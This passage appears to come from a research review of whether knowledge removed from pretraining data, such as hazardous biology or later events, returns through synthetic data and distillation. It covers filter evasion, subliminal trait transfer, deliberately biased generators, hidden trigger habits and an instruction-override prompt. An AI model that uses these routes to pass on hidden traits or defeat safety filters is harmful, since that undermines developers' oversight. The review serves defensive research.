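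To screen for facts, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each conversation and judge whether it referred to anything that appeared, or first became important, after 1999. They kept a pair only if GPT-4.1 found nothing and gave its highest confidence score. This left 67,136 pairs written by GPT-3, 356,886 from Tulu 3 (the Allen Institute for AI's instruction collection), and about a thousand simple exercises. Every model in the family used this one set, including those with much later cutoffs. He and colleagues acknowledge that the screen isn't flawless.

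They then tested for leaks with six presidential elections and six major events. In the election test, the prompt lists three presidents in order and the model fills in the next one. The 26 models correctly answered 67 of 83 questions about presidents and 76 of 80 about events from before their cutoffs. They answered none of the 73 questions about later presidents or the 76 about later events correctly.

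He and colleagues take this as a sign that nothing leaked. It does rule out a gross failure, because the models could usually name a president they had read about. But the models are weak, winning at most 17% of comparisons with the slightly larger Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat. All ten models with cutoffs from 2015 onwards named "George W." as the winner in 2008 instead of Barack Obama. Since years of news about Obama didn't lead these models to the right answer, one stray sentence in the instruction data could easily leave no trace in their answers.

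HISTORY-EVENT has a similar problem with its smallest models. TimeCapsuleLLM, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from 1800 to 1875, leaked no later events, but it recalled only 0.5% of the earlier ones. Luo and colleagues report both numbers together because leaking no later events means little if a model can barely recall earlier ones.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, used a similar screen for models of up to 4 billion parameters. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-nano keep only examples without dated content. The six public collections they used, mostly written by models, shrank from 742,055 examples to 660,421, a drop of 11%. The mathematics collections lost under 1%, while the two that teach a model to follow instructions lost 15%. Kelly and colleagues also removed long and non-English examples, which may account for part of the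 drop, but the difference suggests that the risk from synthetic data depends heavily on its subject.

Yan and colleagues doubt that screening can work well enough, because later knowledge in a chatbot's answers is hard to detect. They also tried a more sensitive way to measure hindsight, asking models whether each of 61,290 news headlines about companies was good or bad for the share price. They then compared a model whose training stopped before the year in question with the newest model in the same family, which had been trained on text about the outcome. Where the two disagreed, the newer model's extra information predicted the next day's returns far too well to be chance.

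Separate trading tests by He and colleagues and by Kelly and colleagues found little advantage from later knowledge, so the size of the effect is unsettled. The newer models were also trained on text from entire later years, far more than a leak through instruction data would supply. But pooling tens of thousands of small effects can reveal differences that a test of twelve famous facts would miss.

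### A contaminated corpus that passed its tests

In *Lüshi-1840*, a study of old Chinese texts, Liu (2026) checked both the training corpus and the model and got conflicting results. Liu trained the 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 books that were supposed to date from before 1840. The digital collections gave no dates, so Liu first tried dating each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

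For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date the books from their titles and opening lines. Claude only labeled each book, so none of Claude's writing entered the corpus. Liu then checked for late material using signs that the cleaning rules hadn't relied on. At least four whole books appeared to be from after 1840, and a medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

None of Liu's tests on the model exposed this. The main test measures how hard it is for the model to predict historical accounts of each year, relative to a modern model. By this measure, accounts of events after 1840 were 38% harder to predict than accounts of events up to 1820, which looks like a working cutoff. When Liu added a large body of later court records to a smaller model's training data, that model's gap fell from 33% to 16%. The test can therefore detect large additions of later text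 but not a handful of books.

A few books from after the cutoff may not matter much to a historian. But if O'Brien and colleagues are right that a few documents can hold a laboratory method, a developer would need to detect contamination as small as what Liu's tests missed.

### Test questions that come back

Developers try to remove benchmark questions from training data so that the scores reflect ability rather than memory. They usually search for long runs of words that match the test. This search can miss a question that a generator has reworded, even if no one intended to evade it.

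In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the questions in the MMLU exam, then trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the result. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, close to GPT-4's 86.4%, although an ordinary search for matching words would have found little overlap between the rephrased questions and the originals. They did this on purpose, so the gain is an upper limit on what would happen by accident.

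They also looked in existing datasets for accidental overlap with HumanEval, a programming test. Samples of two large pretraining collections, RedPajama and StarCoder-Data, contained versions of 8% to 18% of its problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 of the 164 problems, or about 13%. Some of these may be coincidences, since HumanEval includes simple tasks that anyone writing programming exercises might think of. They also didn't measure how much those 21 problems raise a model's score. Still, the CodeAlpaca result shows that generated data can contain close variants of test questions without anyone requesting them, which no one has shown for hazardous biology.

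Distillation can pass test answers to a student model even when the student's training text doesn't contain the questions. In *Data Laundering* (2024), Mansurov, Sakip and Aji trained a teacher model on the test questions of benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. They then used the teacher's outputs to train a student on different questions that a developer could legitimately use, such as medical exams. The student, a two-layer model too small to work out the answers itself, scored up to 75% on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%.

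This is the clearest case of excluded knowledge passing through a generator's probabilities, and someone who inspected only the medical questions wouldn't have noticed it. But it is an extreme case, because the researchers had trained the teacher specifically on the test, while hazardous text is a tiny part of an ordinary generator's training data. A multiple-choice score also requires only a tendency to pick the right option, which is far less information than a working method.

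### How far the comparison with hazardous knowledge goes

Knowledge of later events, test questions and hazardous facts can return through a generator's synthetic data, however carefully the developer cleans the pretraining corpus. In each case, the source is also hard to identify, because a model's answers look the same whether the knowledge survived in the corpus or came from the generator.

Usable hazardous knowledge would probably leak less often than knowledge of later events. Almost any modern text can mention a recent president or a website, and Kelly and colleagues' screen removed about one in seven examples from some collections. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens should be much rarer in a generator's ordinary output. A leaked election result also fits in a single sentence, whereas a laboratory method may need many correct details in the right order.

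A date cutoff is also easier to define than hazardous knowledge. Whether the International Labour Organization existed in 1913 is a matter of record, but biologists can reasonably disagree about whether a paper on how a virus adapts to new hosts belongs in a filtered corpus. GPT-4.1 had a fairly clear question to answer about each conversation, but He and colleagues still accepted only its most confident judgements.

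A correct answer about later history is better evidence of a leak than a correct answer about chemistry. A model could not deduce from pre-1913 text that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, so a model that answers correctly must have read about it or guessed well. But a filtered model that answers a chemistry question may have worked out the answer from textbook principles. Researchers who want to measure reintroduction should therefore prefer facts that nobody could infer, such as the results of particular measurements.

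Less leakage is also tolerable when the excluded knowledge is hazardous. Talkie's nine later events out of 1,025 would matter little to a historian, but a similar rate for laboratory methods would be much harder to accept, because a single complete method could be enough to do harm.

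## Can synthetic text be screened for what was filtered out?

The obvious remedy is to run the same filter over the synthetic data as over the web corpus. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their midtraining mix, and the filter removed some model-written biology. But they built it to recognise scientific papers and web pages, while a generator produces lessons, quiz answers and reasoning traces. Nobody seems to have measured how many hazardous passages such a filter misses in ordinary text of that kind.

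### How a two-stage filter works

The first stage is the keyword list. To make it, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to search 15,231 papers from the WMDP-Bio collection for scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. They then used the model to assess whether each term on its own suggested biological risk, and dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The list is still broad and includes "memory b cells", "taq dna polymerase" (a standard laboratory enzyme) and even "bioinformatics".

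Documents with at least two listed terms go to the second stage, a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores long documents in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold.

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant. The keyword list had a recall of 98% on two sets of test documents, with a precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other. The classifier raises precision by releasing documents that the list flagged by mistake. But it checks only the documents that the list flagged, so the full filter can't have a higher recall than the list.

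The 98% is partly good news for screening synthetic data. Almost all the labelled documents were scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that a filter trained on them would miss the same knowledge in other forms. They had a smaller Llama model rewrite each relevant paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and used the rewrites for both training and testing. As a result, a model wrote about three quarters of the relevant documents in the first test set, and the list caught nearly all of them. However, the model was working from the text of each paper, so it probably kept many of the technical terms.

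The second test set added web pages, but it is little use for measuring recall on them. O'Brien and colleagues chose pages that the list had already flagged, so the list couldn't miss any. Their published totals fit this, with about 194 missed documents in each set. Llama classified only about 11% of the flagged web pages as relevant, so the list's precision on web text is probably far below 44%. A developer that screened biology lessons with the list alone might discard many harmless ones.

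### Why generated text may get through

Synthetic text written for beginners may not contain the terms on the list. A school lesson might replace a paper's "Taq polymerase" with "the enzyme that copies DNA". If the lesson contains fewer than two listed terms, it isn't sent to the classifier.

Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, change subject, and try out ideas that the final answer doesn't use. A classifier trained on papers, lectures, exams and articles has had little training on such text, and one sentence on a filtered topic may not raise the score of a long passage about something else.

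Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that a classifier's results on one kind of text can poorly predict its results on another. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. A version of Claude without refusals answered WMDP questions to provide the harmful examples, and Claude answered ordinary science questions to provide the harmless ones. They compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude, prompted with a description of harmful content, scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

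Claude was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small model. The two steps together worked worse than the small model alone, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differed too much from the generated ones.

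A developer screening synthetic data has the reverse problem, because its filter was probably tuned on real documents. The high F1 scores show that classifiers can recognise a generated answer to a question about weapons. Ordinary synthetic data is harder to screen, because the hazardous part may be a single sentence in a cell biology lesson. The developer could test its filter on its own generator's output in each format. It could probably also use a better classifier than it runs on the web crawl, since a large model needs less compute to read a document than to write one.

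### Repeated and scattered facts

A recall of 98% applies to documents, and a generator may state the same fact in many of them. Suppose a screen misses 2% of relevant documents at random. If a fact appears in n documents, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that at least one copy gets past the screen is about 4% for a fact in two papers and 64% for a fact that a generator has repeated in 50 lessons. One surviving lesson may teach the student little, as the experiments with invented biographies suggest. But a screen that misses one plainly worded lesson will probably miss others like it.

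Facts can also be scattered across documents. If the method for making a vaccine has eight steps, eight answers to different questions could each mention one. Each answer would look like ordinary biology, so a filter that scores documents separately would be unlikely to delete any of them, and the student would train on all eight. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Combining steps into a working method is harder, because a model often fails to connect facts that no single text connects, so scattering also makes the knowledge harder to learn.

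Adding more document classifiers may not help much. Friedrich and colleagues filtered their image generators' training data by removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged. This discarded 14.7% of the pictures, compared with 1.2% with one classifier, but the share of unsafe output fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. This result for pictures may not hold for facts, though.

### Labelling words instead of documents

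A screen that labels individual tokens can delete one sentence from a reasoning trace and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford made their token labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They had Claude find the features related to medicine and kept 600 after checks. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

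This was too slow for a whole corpus, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. It reads the text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to biology or computing. On web pages, it reached an F1 score of 0.894. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about one medical token in ten.

Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can filter well if the developer lowers its threshold, so that it deletes more text, and has enough computing power for pretraining. Deleting more text is less of a problem with synthetic data than with web data, because a developer that deletes too many lessons can generate more. But Rathi and Radford built their classifier from academic papers and web pages and didn't test it on a generator's lessons or traces. They also note that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing any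 knowledge of it, and a classifier that detects knowledge will miss that text.

### Restricting the generator's prompts and words

A developer could also run the filter over the prompts before generating any text and drop those that mention the removed subject, which would save the compute needed to generate lessons from them. This would stop direct requests, but a generator can bring up the subject even when the prompt doesn't mention it, especially while reasoning.

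Restricting the generator's words gives tighter control. The developer could borrow TypewriterLM's rule, which limits each answer to the words and numbers of its source passage. If the passage has already passed the filter, the generator can't add a technique's name or a measurement it learned in training. A simple script can enforce this without identifying which facts are dangerous, so the developer doesn't need a biology classifier.

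The rule suits short answers about a document. It can't work for closed-book lessons, which have no source, and it would rule out most reasoning traces. It also limits the variety of wording that makes synthetic data useful. A generator can still arrange permitted words into a claim the passage doesn't make, though a detailed method would be hard to write that way.

### Confining what the screen misses

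Another approach accepts that some hazardous text will get through and tries to control where the model stores it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, describe selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved part.
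- Text labelled as safe trains the model with the reserved part switched off, so the model learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, they set the reserved part to zero. The method works because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved part too. Once that part has begun to specialise, the model relies on it for the subject, and further learning about the subject tends to happen there.

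Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

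The researchers then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, it performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered articles, but it required about 5% more computing. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology, the same as for a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

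Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small for tests such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues developed the idea into the switchable modules described earlier and tested them in larger models. When they hid half the labels, their method removed much more of the unwanted ability than filtering did.

For synthetic data, the main doubt is whether text that the screen misses would behave like the unlabelled Spanish stories. Shilov and colleagues withheld labels artificially, so the unlabelled stories were just as Spanish as the labelled ones. A screen would miss lessons because they differ from the labelled papers, and a model might store them outside the reserved part for the same reason. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question, along with how to train such a model to follow instructions. If a developer deletes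 the reserved part before post-training, any hazardous facts in later synthetic data will go into the parts that remain.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

All of these methods depend on the hazardous content being somewhere in the text. Research on subliminal learning shows that a generator can also change a student trained on its text when the text has no visible connection to the change.

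*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Cloud's team told a generator model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only replies made up of numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the student, on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was much more likely to choose cats. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a repetition with Qwen2.5-7B in which the student chose cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary generator.

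The usual explanation depends on the generator and student starting from the same weights. Making the generator prefer cats slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those numbers by changing in the same direction, which also moves it towards preferring cats. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

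Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one.

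However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. They also got transfer between models with different starting weights, though the effect was much weaker. When generator and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

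Pairs of models with the same starting weights but different pretraining text are the closest match to a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. Among the OLMo pairs of this kind, 37% of students passed the same test, typically by 2 points.

Other replications also give mixed results. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one preference rose from 30.5% to 40.4% in models that handle images, but the effect's strength varied by model and preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and others in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Ordinary synthetic data also covers many subjects, so different starting weights do not fully prevent transfer.

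### Bias in harmless-looking stories

In August 2026, Cho, Kim and colleagues published a more realistic test, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*. They deliberately corrupted and biased generator models, then had them write stories, code and mathematics solutions. They removed any text that mentioned the targeted group, first with a keyword filter and then with a language model to catch indirect references. To measure bias, they asked student models questions that gave too little information to answer, such as which of two people had committed a crime, and scored how far the answers favoured the stereotype.

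When students trained on stories from their own model family, their bias scores rose by an average of 16 to 25 points, measured at the worst point in each training run. Code had a smaller effect, and mathematics had almost none, perhaps because a solution leaves little freedom in what to write. The effect was also weaker between model families. When trained on Llama's stories, Mistral's scores rose by an average of 7 points instead of 19, and OLMo became slightly less biased. Text from an uncorrupted generator reduced bias, so these results are evidence about sabotage more than about ordinary synthetic data.

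Cho and colleagues also tried to detect the bias statistically. They tested whether a model assigned the text a higher probability after a statement of the suspected stereotype than after neutral statements of the same form. This test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of the 12 clean ones. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the direction in which such data pushes a model's weights during training may also be a signal.

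The statistical test works only if the screener knows which bias to look for. A developer could try a similar test for hazardous knowledge, but might have to write out each fact it wanted to test for. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Have detailed facts passed this way?

Passing on a preference teaches a student model little, because a student that comes to favour owls already knew what an owl was. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most experiments with such preferences can't even show whether the student acquired the preference or just became more likely to mention the animal.

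Cho and colleagues' results also suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the student already has. Stories meant to carry a stereotype raised the share of biased answers by 26 to 62 percentage points, while stories meant to carry the opposite belief, which is presumably rarer in pretraining data, changed answers by less than 5 points. A filtered model that never learned a laboratory method would have little for such text to strengthen.

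In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing new knowledge. They created a tiny neural network with random settings that turns four numbers into four others. No pretraining text could contain its rule, and a generator needed 50,000 examples to learn it well. The generator then continued lists of words and answered everyday requests. The researchers removed any outputs containing digits or words related to the task, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

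They ran similar experiments with letter counting, which the student could already do, but poorly, and with a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. In the table, "probabilities" means the probabilities the generator assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens.

| What the generator had learned | What the student learned from | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
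| letter counting | text | 44.1% correct | 26.6% with text from an ordinary generator |
| letter counting, with a student from another model family | text | 9.5% correct | 9.3% with text from an ordinary generator |
| the random network | text | 0% of the variation explained | 27% for a simple linear formula |
| the random network | probabilities | 38% of the variation explained | 92% for the generator |
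| French after a woman's name | probabilities | 23.5% of answers in French | 0% after a man's name |

New, arbitrary knowledge therefore passed only partly through unrelated text, and only through the probabilities. From the text alone, the student learned to reply with four numbers, but not which four. Letter counting did pass through text, but only to a student that shared the teacher's base model and already had some of the skill.

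Nobody appears to have shown a detailed fact, such as a measurement or a laboratory step, passing from one model to another through unrelated text. A developer whose generator comes from another model family, and who trains only on the generator's text, has much more reason to worry about lessons that state hazardous facts openly than about hidden transfer. The risk of hidden transfer is greater for a developer that distils from the probabilities of an unfiltered twin. Screening those probabilities helps but may not be enough. Dubiński and colleagues had already removed digits and task-related words from the probabilities they used. When Tang and colleagues removed the names of animals, the transfer of an animal preference fell sharply but didn't stop.

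Enough text might also make up for the missing probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues passed on the French rule through text alone when they used 4.5 million number sequences, 50 times as many as they used with probabilities. The student then answered in French up to 17% of the time. The researchers don't report trying the random network with 50 times as much text.

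## Can the generator be kept ignorant too?

Screening checks a generator's output for hazardous knowledge. A developer could instead try to keep that knowledge out of the output by filtering the generator's own training data, making an existing generator unlearn the subject, or using a generator that knows the subject but refuses dangerous requests. Refusal takes the least work, because commercial chatbots are already trained to do it, but it offers the least protection.

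### A generator that refuses

Refusal training will rarely stop the generator from writing biology lessons, because a developer's request for them isn't dangerous. If the prompt asks how chemists purify proteins, a generator trained to refuse dangerous requests will still answer from what it knows. It will probably leave out the most obviously dangerous details, which helps somewhat. But its training covered single requests from users, not what a student model could learn from a million lessons.

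Training on harmless answers can also make a student model more capable of hazardous work. In the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, training an open model on such answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between it and a stronger model without safeguards. A student whose original training data had been filtered might gain less.

The student doesn't reliably learn the generator's refusals either, so it could pick up the generator's knowledge without them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which imitating a safety-trained teacher could make a student less safe.

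### When a suppressed model teaches a new one

Unlearning might do better, even though it is a weak safeguard for the model that undergoes it. The main evidence comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge that a teacher has but no longer expresses can still reach its student. Rathi and Radford cited the same paper on learning from probabilities.

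The researchers first trained small models to have both abilities they wanted to keep and abilities they wanted to remove. A model with 100 million parameters learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each, and they wanted to remove the Korean. A model with 300 million parameters learned arithmetic alongside English text, and they wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For comparison, they trained matching models from scratch without the unwanted material, which amounts to perfect filtering.

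They then suppressed the unwanted ability with three unlearning methods. The most successful, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over all possible tokens on the unwanted subject. In arithmetic, this cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. The methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labeling all of it.

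Next, they trained a student with random starting weights to match the suppressed model's probabilities on the original training data, including the Korean text. The suppressed model's probabilities on Korean were now almost flat, so the student learned very little of the language.

Finally, they fine-tuned every model on the removed subject for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and used the result from whichever restored the most ability. The suppressed models recovered quickly, while the new students took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as the models that had never seen the subject. The weakest result was in arithmetic with an unlearning method called RMU. That teacher still got 7% of multiplication and division right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%.

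Another of their experiments helps explain this. They took a model that knew Korean and trained it to imitate one that had never seen Korean, until the two gave almost the same outputs. It still relearned Korean quickly. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same Korean-free model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The knowledge had stayed in the first model's weights without showing in the outputs, so the model that started from random weights didn't pick it up.

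This is good news for synthetic data, because a student normally receives a generator's output, not its weights. If a generator's knowledge of a subject never appears in its output, most of that knowledge should not reach a student trained from scratch.

Unlearning also doesn't have to withstand an attack if the generator stays on the developer's own servers. When Shilov and colleagues used the unlearning method RMU to remove biology from a small model, 13 million tokens of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, compared with 85 million for a model trained with their weaker filter. Rathi and Radford found that RMU's disadvantage against filtering grew with model size. Those results matter a great deal for a model whose weights anyone can download, but much less for a private generator.

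The suppression has to hold while the generator is in use, though. Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which suppressed knowledge returned after harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, or when someone reworded the question. A developer might well fine-tune a generator to write better lessons, and would likely prompt it about each subject in many different wordings. It would be safer to do the unlearning after any other training, then check the generator's output in every format it will write.

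### Starting from a damaged copy

Training a new student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by having it imitate its undamaged self. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × N

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights.

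Raising α made the repaired models slower to relearn, but repairing them took more training. With α at 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing.

These partly damaged copies show that the more of the old model a student keeps, the more easily it recovers the old knowledge. A developer that makes its student by trimming down an unfiltered model therefore shouldn't expect the student to lack that knowledge. Shared weights also make it easier for traits to pass from one model to another through unrelated text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this effect without specifying the trait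 in advance.

Lee and colleagues' only test on hazardous subjects used such a copy. They applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to try to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP measures. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. The repaired models relearned the material more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, but their score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 55% to 49%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off.

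Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used for pretraining. When they set α to 0.6, the repaired model scored 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. A company with the original data and more compute could probably do better. Still, the finding that a fresh student does not learn the removed knowledge is based on tests of Korean and arithmetic in models of at most 300 million parameters.

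### What later work adds

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale, or with a suppressed generator that writes the student's training text. Lee and colleagues trained their students to match the teacher's probabilities on existing text. This should be a harder test of suppression in one respect, because probabilities can reveal more than the words a generator writes. It was easier in another, because the teacher's flat probabilities trained the student to be unsure about Korean, whereas a suppressed generator writing biology lessons would only leave material out, if the suppression held.

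*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which teachers do use their knowledge. The researchers trained teachers on test questions and then trained students on text that the teachers wrote. One student, Gemma-4B, rose from 29.29% to 35.86% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Those percentages fit the 198-question version of the test, where the gain would be 13 questions, so chance could account for some of it. A smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 50% to 57.25% on a set of school science questions.

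The same researchers gave teachers a hidden habit of refusing whenever a trigger appeared. Students picked up the habit only weakly from the teachers' text but much more strongly from their probabilities. Both results fit the idea that a student learns what its teacher expresses. They also suggest that a developer whose generator has suppressed knowledge should train on the generator's text and not its probabilities, unless the developer has checked that the suppression affects both.

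Telling the generator in its prompt to avoid a subject is easier, but other instructions can override that one. *DUET* (2026) describes a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter, a subject the researchers wanted a model to stop discussing. A prompt that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions undid much of the effect. It had less effect on a model trained to imitate the instructed one. A developer has no reason to sabotage its own prompts, but a web page it supplies for rewriting could contain instructions that override them.

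### A generator that never learned

Filtering the generator's own training data removes the need to trust that its hazardous knowledge has been suppressed. For source-grounded rewriting, this may not make the generator's output much worse. *BeyondWeb* reports that the quality of a generator didn't predict the quality of its rewritten text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing Gemma 3 generators of very different sizes, using student models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, as did a third study with Llama models.

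| Work | Generators compared, in parameters | Where extra size stopped helping much |
|---|---|---|
| *BeyondWeb* | 1 to 8 billion | 3 billion |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | 270 million to 27 billion | about 1 billion |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | 3 to 70 billion | 8 billion |

In the Llama study, one kind of rewritten text was consistently worse when the 70-billion-parameter model wrote it. An earlier project, REWIRE, had concluded, however, that rewriting needs large models. If a model of a few billion parameters is enough, a developer can afford to train a filtered one just to write data.

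None of these studies used a filtered generator. A small model knows less about everything, while a filtered one lacks knowledge in a particular area, and average scores on general tests could easily hide how that gap affects a student model's knowledge of immunology. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's headline score and still lose other abilities. A developer that switches to a filtered generator should therefore test the student separately on neighbouring sciences.

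Keeping the generator ignorant causes more problems for closed-book lessons, where the generator has to supply the facts. A filtered model may still answer when prompted about the subject it lacks. Rathi and Radford's filtered models produced medical terms but almost always used them wrongly. One wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Lessons like that would fill the student's training data with errors, and the experiment with false papers suggests that errors aren't a dependable way to keep a model ignorant. The developer would do better to drop those prompts or supply a document that has passed the filter.

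A generator's training data can also be filtered more strictly than a public model's, because no user talks to the generator. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering with their keyword list alone removed slightly more of the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio than using the list and classifier together, but it also reduced general knowledge more. That loss isn't worth it for a chatbot, but it may be for a model whose job is to rephrase web pages.

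### The same problem one step back

A generator trained on filtered data has to learn to follow instructions before it can write lessons, and most public instruction data comes from unfiltered chatbots. If the developer trains the generator on that data, the generator may learn what the filter removed and pass it on to the model trained on its lessons.

A developer can easily train on text from other models without noticing. In the WMDP test, 29% of the text that Lee and colleagues used to repair their models was chat data written by Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen models. The danger was limited because the student learned the suppressed teacher's probabilities, not the words of the chats. A developer that trained on the words themselves wouldn't have this protection.

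Some of a teacher model's training text may even reach the student intact. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher can reproduce its training data, any student trained on its output is exposed to that data too.

The knowledge should fade with each generation, though. Let r be the share of the missing knowledge that each model passes to the next. After n generations, the share left is

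rⁿ

If r were 20%, the first student would have 20% of the knowledge, the second 4% and the third 0.8%. The 20% is invented, and nobody has run the experiment that would measure the real figure. The calculation also assumes that each generation learns the subject only from the one before. A single new batch of lessons from an unfiltered generator would bring the share back to 20%. The loss would probably be uneven, since the facts that generators repeat most often are most likely to survive.

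To end the regress, a developer needs a generator with no unfiltered model anywhere in its ancestry. It could train a model on filtered human text, have that model rewrite the text, and train the next model on both. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) argues that rephrasing is likely to help even when the generator learned from the same data, given enough compute. In one test, models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters got better at answering questions about a small collection of documents after training on rephrasings from a generator of their own size. But this was continued pretraining, so the models had already learned from other text, and the result doesn't show that a generator trained only on filtered text would write well enough.

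TypewriterLM learned to write its own questions from 1,000 that people had checked. A filtered generator might be trained the same way, since biologists could read a thousand examples in full but not millions. If a thousand are enough to teach the generator its job, the regress ends with that checked set.

### Let one model write and another label

A developer can use a model without the hazardous knowledge to write the student's training data, and a model that has it to check the results. The checking model adds no text and only decides whether to keep or delete each document. Each decision carries at most one bit of information, so the model has almost no way of passing on a dangerous method.

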